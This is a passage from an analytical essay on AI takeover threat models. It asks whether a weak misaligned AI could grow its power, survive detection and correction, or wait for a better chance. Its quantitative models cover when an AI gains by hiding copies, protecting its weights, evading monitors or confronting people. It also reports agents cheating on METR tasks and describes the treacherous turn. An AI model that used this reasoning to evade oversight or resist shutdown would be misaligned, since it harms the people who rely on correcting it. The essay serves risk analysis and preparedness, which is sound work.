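It would be a mistake, though, to take the 4.6-fold growth that Epoch measured and conclude that a misaligned AI would catch up in six years. That figure describes all AI capacity, and people own nearly all of it and use it for their own purposes. They would be defending themselves with AI too. If the misaligned AI's capacity grows by a factor of *a* each year and its opponents' capacity by a factor of *h*, the time to draw level is

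years = log(10,000) ÷ log(*a* ÷ *h*).

If the AI and its opponents both grow 4.6-fold a year, the AI never catches up. If the AI grows 9.2-fold a year while its opponents grow 4.6-fold, it catches up in about 13 years. To catch up in six years, it would have to grow about 21-fold a year.

An AI that bought its chips on the open market would struggle to grow that fast, because it would be bidding against every other customer. It might do better by stealing the use of existing chips, since its growth wouldn't then depend on how fast factories could make new ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for only about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. But most people run Firefox on ordinary computers, which are little use for running a leading model. Getting into a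 well-guarded data centre and staying there is much harder. An AI could also discover more efficient software and keep it secret, which would let it run more copies of itself on whatever hardware it had.

The disadvantage is much smaller if the misaligned AI is a model that people already use widely. Suppose one model runs 30% of the world's agents, all its copies are misaligned, and they act together. The starting ratio is then 3 to 7, and little more than one doubling of that ratio would make the two sides equal. As long as the model kept its market share, it would grow along with AI as a whole. People could still switch off the copies despite their large numbers, because the copies would be using computers that their opponents own.

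Power includes money, weapons and allies as well as computing capacity, so an AI that caught up in computing could still be weaker overall. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggests treating control of more than half of the world's economic output as an upper limit on what a takeover would require, because an AI with that much could probably complete the takeover by military force. The actual threshold might be much lower if an AI could use persuasion or exploit some weakness in human institutions.

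### Reasons it might take longer

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis assume very rapid growth without enough evidence. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and one stage of research that nobody can speed up may hold back all the others.

There is good evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers in the world rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Researchers also duplicate one another's work, so a hundred times as many of them working for a year might speed up progress only about 30 times. One reply is that the forecast of a century of progress in a decade already allows for both effects, because it relies on research effort growing by far more than enough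 to offset them. That is fair for technology in general, but it doesn't show that AI research can keep itself accelerating, and an estimate of even odds that it can is not a confident prediction.

Running agents in parallel may have its own diminishing returns. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but does much less to expand the range of problems AI can solve. In experiments so far, the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as agents are added and fall far below what models of an intelligence explosion assume. Naam admits that the data is limited, and there is at least one impressive case against his view. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but one success isn't enough to tell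 how much the swarm added to what the model could have done alone. Naam's objection weakens the idea of a feedback loop more than it weakens Karnofsky's argument, which doesn't require superintelligence, only a huge amount of human-level work that a million agents could do even if they were no cleverer together than one.

Experiments are another bottleneck. An AI can think about a new battery for the equivalent of a thousand years, but somebody still has to build one and see how long it lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, that simulations could replace some of the rest, and that so much thinking would make each remaining experiment far more useful. They also tried a more pessimistic model, in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in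 research effort makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast as it does now, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear" once ideas also get harder to find. Because the result depends so much on this one assumption, a century of progress in a decade looks like a serious possibility but not one to count on.

Chips limit growth more directly. Li and Bye's count depends on the supply of memory, and delays in building data centres could leave new chips idle. The 4.6-fold growth in total AI chip capacity over one year was also unusually fast. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an account of Epoch's estimate on the Russian technology site iXBT, attributes much of it to a change of chip design. Epoch calculates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but expects only a 2.2-fold gain from the next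 generation. When Epoch checked its figures against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300's performance was about half of what it had calculated.

Better software can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and an AI that steals computing time doesn't have to wait for new chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, which made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. But when chips are scarce, their owners have more reason to check what is running on them.

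## Whether small gains would survive detection and correction

Gaining power quickly does an AI little good if people keep taking that power back, as the early-weakness argument assumes they would. Carlsmith describes how this correction could work and how it could fail.

### Correction and warning shots

Correction, as Carlsmith calls it, would sometimes be easy. A laboratory that sees its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but an AI that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to get rid of.

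Weak systems are the easiest to correct and the most likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at foreseeing that they will be corrected. Carlsmith therefore expects warning shots, which are early, contained cases in which an AI lies to people, breaks out of a test environment or takes resources without permission. Researchers may also provoke such behaviour on purpose, in settings they are confident they can control. The earlier these cases come, the more time people have to understand them before stronger systems arrive.

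*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power in a misaligned way. Bad behaviour is easier to find now. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* notes that METR, which evaluates AI systems, saw agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, often flagrantly. This fits the prediction that weaker systems misbehave in plain view, although cheating on a test isn't an attempt to gain power.

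One correction can also lead to others. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and developers might change how they work. Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries such as the US to use much less nuclear power (probably too little, Carlsmith thinks), and that people have held back from cloning humans, though one might have expected them to try.

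### From seeking power to holding it

An AI that seeks power may fail to gain any, and Carlsmith discusses the obstacles it could face. Many of these obstacles would also make the AI easier to detect.

Governments, banks, data centres and factories will probably all have some monitoring, so secrecy will be hard to maintain. Manufacturing and scientific research need buildings, equipment and workers, which are difficult to hide. Computing capacity is expensive and in demand, and an AI that was very expensive to train might need even more of it to improve itself.

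The AI's success would also depend on how its hacking skill compares with the defences of its own time, which other AI systems may be helping to run.

When an AI needs people for physical work, any of those it recruits might report it. It could take over an automated factory more easily than one that needs a human workforce, so this constraint will weaken as more of the economy is automated. The early-weakness argument depends on the constraint being tight at the start, which is when it is tightest.

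Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that misaligned power-seeking would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. People sometimes mistake a figure like this for the chance of an AI takeover, but it assumes that a good deal has already gone wrong. In particular, it assumes that people have deployed misaligned systems whose power-seeking has done more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Multiplied by the report's probabilities for all the earlier steps, the 40% comes down to about 5% by 2070. (Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe was also about 5% in 2021, and had risen above 10% by May 2022.)

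Reviewers of the report disagreed about the probability of this step, which Thorstad put at 0.5% and Kokotajlo at 95%. These estimates are weak evidence about an AI's first small gains, because they apply only after many attempts at correction have failed.

### Why gradual progress might give people time

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more optimistic that people would notice problems. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he argues that if AI improves gradually, people should see mild versions of any serious safety problem well before a catastrophic one. They could then test remedies on simple systems and adjust them as the systems became more capable. They would also have other AI systems to help them watch for trouble.

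Garfinkel applies this to deception as well. He describes a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be touching the object. If training tends to produce deceptive systems, and millions of systems are in use, some should deceive people clumsily enough to get caught. If 100 systems acted independently and each had a 90% chance of escaping detection, people would expect to catch about ten, and the chance of catching none would be about 0.003%.

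If the 100 systems are copies of one model and people check them all in the same way, their chances of being caught are not independent, and a check that misses one copy may miss every copy. Variety among AI systems would therefore help people catch them.

Garfinkel accepts that his argument is weaker if progress is more sudden. In 2020 he put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. But smooth progress can still leave little time, as in Davidson's model, where the main transition takes about three years. Garfinkel says he has trouble imagining that nobody would notice a serious problem over decades of gradual progress. It is easier to imagine people noticing one in the second year of a three-year transition and still not dealing with it by the end.

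### If any detection ends the attempt

Suppose an AI has to take *n* steps, people have a chance *p* of detecting each one, and any detection ends the attempt. The AI's chance of getting through all *n* steps is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of detection per step | Attempts that survive 20 steps | Attempts that survive 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% |

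The early-weakness argument doesn't require people to be good at spotting any particular step. A 5% chance of catching each of 60 steps would stop about 19 attempts out of 20, but at 1% per step, more than half would get through.

The number of steps matters as much as the chance of detection at each step. An AI that has to grow 10,000-fold could do it in about 13 doublings or about 51 steps of 20% each. If the chance of detection is 5% per step, about half of attempts would survive the doublings, but only 7% would survive the smaller steps. People are more likely to notice a doubling than a 20% rise, however, so taking bigger steps wouldn't necessarily improve an AI's odds. Nobody knows how quickly the risk of detection rises with step size, so the formula is of little use for predicting whether an AI's gains would survive.

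In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complains that someone who splits an event into many steps, assigns a moderate probability to each and multiplies them will get a tiny total, even when the steps have a common cause that makes them succeed or fail together. Soares is criticizing Carlsmith's low estimate of catastrophe, but the objection applies equally well to a low estimate of an AI's chances of staying hidden.

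For example, suppose that half of all misaligned systems face a 10% chance of detection per step, while people can't detect the other half at all. The average chance of detection per step is still 5%, but about 50% of the attempts now survive 60 steps, instead of 5%. After 20 steps without a detection, the chance that a system is undetectable has risen from 50% to 89%. A long period without detections is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

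The number of systems that try also matters. If 100 systems each make an independent attempt of 60 steps, with a 5% chance of detection per step, there is a 99.4% chance that people catch at least one at the first step, as Garfinkel would expect. If people then shut down only the systems they catch, there is also a 99% chance that at least one other system gets through all 60 steps. In this example, the early warning protects people only if they use it to stop the attempts they haven't found.

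### If detection removes only what people find

Suppose the AI exists as many separate copies, and finding some of them doesn't lead people to the rest. If the number of copies grows by 20% each period and people then remove a share *r* of them, the population multiplies by 1.2 × (1 − *r*) each period. It therefore keeps growing unless people remove at least about 17% of the copies each time.

Small differences around that threshold have large effects. If people remove 10% per period, the population grows to about 100 times its original size after 60 periods. If they remove 20%, it shrinks to less than a tenth. The threshold also rises with the growth rate. If the population doubled every period, people would have to remove half of it each period to keep it level.

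In this model, people can make thousands of successful corrections and still lose. If they had shut down 10,000 rogue copies last month, they couldn't tell whether they were winning without an estimate of how many were left.

Early weakness still matters, because people have by far their best chance of stopping an AI while it has very few copies. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being removed in a period and, if it survives, a 20% chance of making one more copy. The population grows by 8% a period on average, but a single copy has a 56% chance of dying out along with all its descendants, because people may find it before it has spread. If the AI starts with ten copies, the chance that they all die out is only 0.3%.

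People can also improve with practice. If they start by removing 10% per period and raise that rate by one percentage point each period, the population peaks after seven periods at about a third above its original size, then declines. Carlsmith's corrective feedback would look like this if it worked. The example assumes that people learn faster than the AI does.

### Which model is closer to the truth

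Much of the disagreement about correction is about which of these two models applies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, reviewed Carlsmith's report and thought it made correction look too hard. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner 2021), he argues that powerful and badly aligned agents, such as China and Amazon, already exist and that competition keeps them in check. A dangerous AI would likewise face many other AI systems, and it would need a large share of the world's computing capacity, which people could physically cut off. He suggests that the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and that missiles could destroy data centres.

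Carlsmith replies that Aschenbrenner seems to be assuming here that people would correct every grab for power short of taking over the world. Carlsmith expects some to last. An AI that had copied itself onto the internet and was quietly making money, or had persuaded a company to do what it wanted, might become one of the many problems the world lives with. Carlsmith also doubts that an AI, once trained, would need much of the world's computing capacity to be a serious threat. Competition among AI systems wouldn't necessarily help people either, just as competition among humans hasn't made chimpanzees more powerful.

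Whether small gains survive probably depends most on who controls the copies of the model. If the model is closed, catching one copy misbehaving can end the whole attempt, provided the developer treats the discovery as evidence about every copy rather than a fault in one. If the weights are open or stolen, people can remove only the copies they find. This is a good reason to protect model weights, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments to do in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

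A single attempt could also pass from one situation to the other. An AI might begin on its developer's servers, where any detection would end the attempt, and later have copies in places that no single owner controls. If reaching that point took 20 steps with a 5% risk of detection at each, about 36% of attempts would get there, and people would then have to find copies faster than the AI made new ones. The early-weakness argument is much stronger before that point than after it.

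### Systems that try only what they expect to get away with

In both models, detection is a matter of luck, but a capable AI might choose steps that people are unlikely to detect. Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will detect, whether or not the systems have become any safer. People might then wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that the earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were stupid. There might even be hardly any warning shots, since an AI may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to see why it should avoid getting caught.

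Garfinkel doubts that AI would go straight from honesty to flawless deception. Children lie a lot even though adults often catch them, and he suspects that people have to practise lying to get good at it. If AI systems also need practice, their early attempts would create evidence. Among many systems of different abilities, some should also be overconfident.

Caution would also slow an AI's growth. An AI that takes only the safest half of its opportunities might grow by 10% per period instead of 20%, and people would then need to remove only 9% of its power each period to stop the growth. Removing even that much might be harder, because the AI would still be taking the steps that people are least likely to notice. But if its opponents are growing faster than it is, it falls further behind while it stays hidden.

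This objection seriously weakens the hope that warning shots will keep coming. It does less to weaken the claim that gaining power gradually is difficult, because an AI that passes up every small gain isn't gaining power gradually. Whether an AI would choose to wait is a separate question.

### Fixes that hide the problem

Developers may respond to a warning shot by training away the behaviour they saw. Carlsmith gives the example of penalising a system for lying, which could teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Soares imagines a developer that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until no such plans appear, and carries on despite warnings that the training has changed only what shallow diagnostic tools can detect.

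Carlsmith thinks that discovering an AI's explicit plan to kill everyone would cause great alarm, but is less sure that subtler signs would. A bad fix could be worse than none, because it could make attempts harder to detect while making people feel safer. If it lowered the chance of detection at each step from 5% to 1%, the share of attempts that survive 60 steps would rise from about 5% to 55%.

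Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some of their tests out of training, so that the AI hasn't learned to pass those tests. They can also take back what an AI has gained without repairing its goals, because closing an account or cutting off a server works just as well on a system whose goals haven't changed. The objection is therefore a good one against retraining a misbehaving system and putting it back to work, but it has little force against taking away the system's access.

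### Developers who press on

Even if every careful developer understood a warning shot, others might carry on. They might think the risk was lower, or accept it for profit or military advantage. Carlsmith points out that this puts pressure on the careful ones to do the same, especially if making a system safe is expensive or makes it perform much worse.

A race to be first doesn't inevitably lower safety standards. Drug companies race too, and Carlsmith suggests that regulation, legal liability and market forces may keep their standards up. Aschenbrenner thinks societies are if anything too cautious about new technology. The US suspended Johnson & Johnson's coronavirus vaccine because of very rare side effects. No country deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines in 2020, although he thinks such trials could have brought a vaccine into use at least six months sooner. Carlsmith gives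 gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as an example of too little caution.

Vaccines show that governments can be slow to approve a new product. They are weaker evidence that governments would stop a profitable product that a billion people already used, although the forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 is a partial precedent.

Competition is also more likely to prevent other companies from learning from one company's incident than to stop that company from dealing with it. A developer whose AI is stealing its computing capacity has a selfish reason to stop it, even under intense competition, but much less reason to delay its next model because a rival's AI misbehaved.

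### Noticing without stopping

Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of a warning that wasn't enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. Garfinkel accepts the example, but says people are much better off knowing how the climate will change than waking up one day to find it completely different.

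Carlsmith also notes that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to whoever caused it than harm from climate change, and that far fewer companies can build a leading AI model than can burn coal. For small thefts of money or computing capacity, the comparison with climate change looks too pessimistic, because the victim usually wants to stop them and can often do so alone. The comparison fits better when stopping the harm burdens one group and benefits everyone else.

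Soares prefers the example of the coronavirus, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He bet that it wouldn't end gain-of-function research worldwide, and he expects people to fail to act on a warning about AI too. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anybody got it under control, Carlsmith would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thinks it unlikely, because few systems would be strong enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone else.

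People may also want to stop an AI but not know how. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have focused almost entirely on preventing a loss of control and neglected how to respond to one. He separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Everyone had noticed the attack, but one of the participants' main needs was still to find out who or what was behind it.

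The remedies get worse as the AI spreads. Vermeer, also at the research organisation RAND, examined three ways the United States might act alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, or releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect. A government would hesitate to use either against an AI that had so far stolen only a few million dollars, even if it was certain the AI existed.

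As an AI grows, people may therefore be willing to remove a smaller share of its gains, whereas the corrective feedback loop requires that share to rise. Carlsmith considers the possibility that people would decide correction required giving up too much, and would share power with the AI instead. This arrangement might not last, since an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and would have more opportunities to get it.

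## Whether a weak AI would act, wait or cooperate

The early-weakness argument also assumes that an AI able to plan would expect people to correct it and so would hold back. But a weak AI can act now, wait until it is stronger, or cooperate permanently. Waiting and cooperating look much the same from outside, so people can't tell from an AI's conduct alone which it has chosen.

### The treacherous turn

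Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its own goals. Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* explains how the same goals could produce both kinds of behaviour. A weak AI gets more from trading with people than from fighting them, and cooperating gives its programmers no reason to switch it off or change its goals. These reasons no longer apply once the AI can take what it wants and resist its operators.

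Bostrom was responding to the proposal that developers test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it proved friendly. Friendly and unfriendly systems would both have reason to pass, so passing is weak evidence of friendliness. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces the general worry back to Alan Turing in 1951, and describes the modern version as the claim that AI systems would have an incentive to hide their true objectives until people could no longer interfere.

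The AI doesn't have to plan the turn from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is still weak then, it has a reason to keep the idea to itself. The AI also doesn't have to care about its own survival. If it expects its successor to have similar goals, it might malfunction on purpose to give the engineers false confidence in the next system.

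Bostrom also includes a period of hiding in a longer takeover scenario. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion. Third, it prepares covertly by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping human control. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly.

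In Bostrom's scenario, the AI prepares covertly only after the intelligence explosion. By then it may have what he calls superpowers, meaning that it is better at strategy, hacking or persuasion than the rest of civilisation combined. It is weak only in that people may still control its hardware. The scenario is therefore a poor guide to what an AI with roughly human abilities would do.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) applies the idea to models that learn a goal different from the one their developers are training for. Such a model might perform well in training only to protect its own goal, and "defect" as soon as it no longer needed to. According to the paper, people could probably recover from early defections, even catastrophic ones, but could not recover if society came to rely on many AI systems and they all failed together.

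The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because keeping up many lies quickly gets complicated. This is reasonable for an AI that has to lie constantly. But an AI that waits, does the work people give it and keeps quiet about its long-term plans may have only one big thing to hide.

One problem with the idea of a treacherous turn is that no amount of good behaviour could refute it. On this view, the AI systems people use today might already be waiting until they are powerful enough to act. This possibility is a good reason not to treat good behaviour as proof of good goals, but it doesn't make waiting likely. To judge how likely it is, we need to know what an AI would gain and lose by waiting.

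### What the AI has to weigh

Carlsmith's 2024 essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what an AI could gain or lose by seeking power. The framework applies to an AI that makes and carries out plans, considers plans for taking power, and cares about some outcome in the world for long enough that a takeover could help bring it about.

Such an AI compares its best takeover plan with its best alternative. For Carlsmith, the comparison depends on:

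- how likely the takeover is to succeed
- how much the AI values the situation it would be in afterwards
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how bad a failed attempt would be
- how good its best cooperative alternative is.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith imagines an employee thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal, move abroad and live under a false name. If she fails, the police may catch her. The money would help with almost any goal she has, but if she likes her job and salary, she will probably leave the payment system alone.

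If we ignore any dislike of the methods, the AI should attempt a takeover when

chance of success > (*B* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*),

where *S* is the value of success, *F* the value of failure and *B* the value of the best alternative. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the alternative 0.3, the AI needs a chance of more than 30%. If failure is as bad as success is good, so that *F* is −1, it needs more than 65%.

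Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments, such as those of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, don't need most of this comparison because they assume that the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. It hardly matters how bad failure would be if success is almost certain, and an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough for it to try.

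Bostrom's example of an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip shows how much depends on this assumption. The AI takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure. A takeover could add at most 0.1 percentage points to that, so a 1% risk that people would destroy the paperclip in the fight would make the plan a bad one.

An AI's choice also depends on what condition a takeover would leave the world in. Somebody who would accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom may not want it if the only way to get it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons. An AI may also have goals that a takeover would interfere with. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the week with their family. A month of hacking and building infrastructure would take them away from their family, so staying at home could easily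 be the better choice.

A weak AI faces all these trade-offs. Carlsmith intends the framework to cover smaller grabs for power too, such as an AI resisting retraining or copying itself to another server.

### A formal model of confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models part of this choice mathematically. The AI earns a reward *r* in each time step while it is running. It values a reward one step later at a fraction γ (gamma) of the same reward now, so an AI with a γ of 0.99 is very patient. People shut it down with probability *p* in each step. The AI can also confront them, which always succeeds in this model and permanently removes the risk of shutdown, but brings a one-time loss of *C*.

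The two options are worth

cooperating = *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

confronting = γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*.

The difference between them, confronting minus cooperating, is the AI's confrontation incentive. If we measure everything in units of one step's reward, the AI gains by confronting people when

*C* < γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

For a patient AI with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 steps of reward. Confrontation is worth 99 steps minus whatever reward the AI would lose in the conflict, so the AI chooses confrontation if it would lose less than about 49 steps. With a γ of 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, it chooses confrontation only if it would lose less than about 3.7 steps. With a γ of 0.5 and a 50% risk per step, it doesn't choose confrontation even if it would lose nothing in the conflict, because it cares too little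 about the future it would be securing.

Saklakov then lets people respond. They can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, with roughly these results:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust the AI | High payoff for both | Catastrophe for people; the AI gets the value of confronting |
| People strike first | Moderate payoff for people; nothing for the AI | Low payoff for both |

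If the AI's incentive to confront is zero or more, and both sides know it, peace is unstable. People expect betrayal and strike first, or the AI strikes first. If the incentive is negative, trust and cooperation can last, but this isn't guaranteed, because an AI that expects people to shut it down whatever it does has little to lose by fighting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same problem as a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain an advantage over them and the AI expects them to try to shut it down.

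Saklakov concludes that a capable AI with long-term goals will confront people by default unless it is strongly aligned or institutions restrain it. For a weak AI, that conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that confrontation always works. Suppose instead that a failed attempt ends in shutdown and that fighting costs nothing else. An AI with a γ of 0.99 should then fight only if its chance of success is above these levels:

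| Risk of shutdown per step if it cooperates | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

An AI with a 2% chance of winning would therefore cooperate unless there was about a 50% chance that people would shut it down in the next step. This supports the early-weakness argument, but only while the AI's chances of winning stay at 2%. Saklakov sets aside the possibility that they improve with time, which would be the AI's reason to wait.

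### Acting now or waiting for a better chance

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and it gains nothing in the meantime. It has a 2% chance of success if it acts now and would have a 50% chance later. Acting now is worth 0.02. Waiting is worth 0.5 multiplied by *s*, the chance that the AI will still be running with the same goals when the later opportunity comes. Waiting is better if

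0.5 × *s* > 0.02, or *s* > 4%.

In general, waiting is better when *s* is greater than the chance of success now divided by the chance of success later. For a given later chance, the weakest systems therefore have the most reason to wait. A very weak AI gives up almost nothing by waiting, so waiting can be better even if its chance of lasting is low. An AI with a 20% chance of success now and a 50% chance later would need more than a 40% chance of lasting.

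The AI might be retrained several times while it waited. If its goals had a 50% chance of surviving each round, waiting would be worthwhile through four rounds, when *s* would be about 6%, but not through a fifth, which would reduce *s* to about 3%.

This argument depends on the AI having a much better chance of success later, but people and their own AI systems will also get stronger. If the AI expected its chance to rise only from 2% to 3%, it would need a 67% chance of lasting until then to make waiting worthwhile. If it expected its chance to fall, waiting to attack would be pointless.

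The option of waiting also changes the value of small, covert gains. Suppose an AI waiting for a 50% chance of success could steal some computing capacity, with a 5% risk that people catch it and end the whole attempt. The theft is worthwhile only if it raises the later chance of success above 52.6%, because 0.95 × 52.6% is about 50%. Twenty such thefts would leave the AI only a 36% chance of avoiding detection. Even if they made later success certain, it would do better to steal nothing and wait for its 50% chance.

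So an AI with a good future to protect has a strong reason not to accumulate power in small steps, which is what the early-weakness argument predicts. The exception is a step that makes the AI more likely to last. If hiding one copy of itself raised *s* from 20% to 40%, it would nearly double the AI's prospects even with a 5% risk of detection. A patient AI might therefore pass up money and chips but still try to protect its weights or its goals. People who look only for signs that an AI is gaining resources could miss these attempts.

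### What cooperation has to be worth

Suppose the AI can permanently give up on taking power in return for something it values at *c*, which it gets even if people later replace it. Cooperating is then better for the AI than acting or waiting if *c* is greater than both 0.02 and 0.5 × *s*.

| Chance that the AI lasts (*s*) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Cooperation is best if *c* is above |
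|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In theory, an AI that expects people to replace it soon can be satisfied with a small offer. But these figures assume that its decision is binding. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of avoiding replacement and, if it does, a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 1. Its overall chance of winning is 30%, so it accepts an offer worth 0.35. If it then avoids replacement, its chance of winning rises to 50%, which is worth more than the offer, so it will want to change its mind.

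Cooperation is harder to make attractive if people can't tell an AI that has given up on taking power from one that is waiting, because the waiting AI collects the same benefits in the meantime and still gets its later chance. Cooperation then has to be worth more than 0.5 to beat waiting, however likely people are to replace the AI first. What people could credibly offer, and for how long, depends on how reliably humans and AI would keep their bargains.

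One commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects a misaligned AI to place almost no value on the best cooperative alternative to seizing power, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. The commenter also expects that an AI forced to behave well would choose plans that look harmless while shifting the situation in its favour. If the AI does value cooperation that little, people can't win its cooperation by offering it a better deal and have to rely on keeping its chances of seizing power low.

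Another commenter argues, much as Bales does, that an AI could do better by trading than by fighting. For example, an AI that wanted a huge number of paperclips could sell its labour and buy them. This suggests *c* could be fairly high even for an AI with strange goals. The argument seems right for goals that money can satisfy, but it is less convincing for an AI that wants something people would refuse to sell at any price, such as control over its own retraining.

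How an AI's valuation of extra resources changes as it gains more matters as much as what it wants. If it values each extra unit less than the one before, a modest but secure share of the world might be worth 60% as much to it as the whole world. It would then prefer that share to a gamble with a 50% chance of getting everything and a 50% chance of getting nothing. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and valued the billionth as much as the first, would value the same share much less.

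### AIs that expect early replacement

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that writers on AI risk have concentrated on fast takeovers and overlooked how patient a system that doesn't age could be. But developers can still retire such a system. They now release new versions of their leading models within months, so a current model that waited decades would have to last through dozens of replacements.

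If such a model thought it had only a 1% chance of lasting until the better opportunity, waiting would be worth 0.005 and acting now 0.02. It should therefore act now, even though it would fail 98 times out of 100. This would be too soon for misaligned AI systems as a group, because each failure would warn people of the danger.

The warnings would come with some risk that an attempt would succeed. If 20 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, there would be about a 33% chance that at least one succeeded.

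Expecting replacement doesn't always lead an AI to act early. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier laboratory that expects a general AI uprising within a few years. The model probably won't benefit from the uprising, but the potential gain is so large that it plays along with its training anyway. By the calculation above, a model with no chance today will prefer any chance later. Carlsmith adds that some models might be content to escape and roam the internet, without anybody taking over the world. Such models have more reason to act early, since escaping is easier than taking over.

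Replacement also puts no pressure on an AI whose successor will share its goals. The *s* in the calculation can then refer to the goals instead of the individual model. A developer that trained each new version in much the same way as the last might keep passing on the same hidden goal, and every version could leave the attempt to a later one. Replacement creates pressure only if it makes the successor's goals uncertain.

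Saklakov's model suggests that replacing AIs more often could make them more likely to fight. In the version that allows for failure, an AI needs a 51% chance of success to fight when the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, but only 9% when the risk is 10%. Raising the risk from 1% to 10% would make an AI with a 20% chance switch from cooperating to fighting, while one with a 5% chance would still cooperate. Threatening to replace an AI is therefore safest while it has almost no chance of winning.

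### Whether an AI would want that much power

The calculations so far assume that the AI wants to take over. Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence doesn't establish this, because people conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The case for catastrophe needs the strongest, that many agents would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

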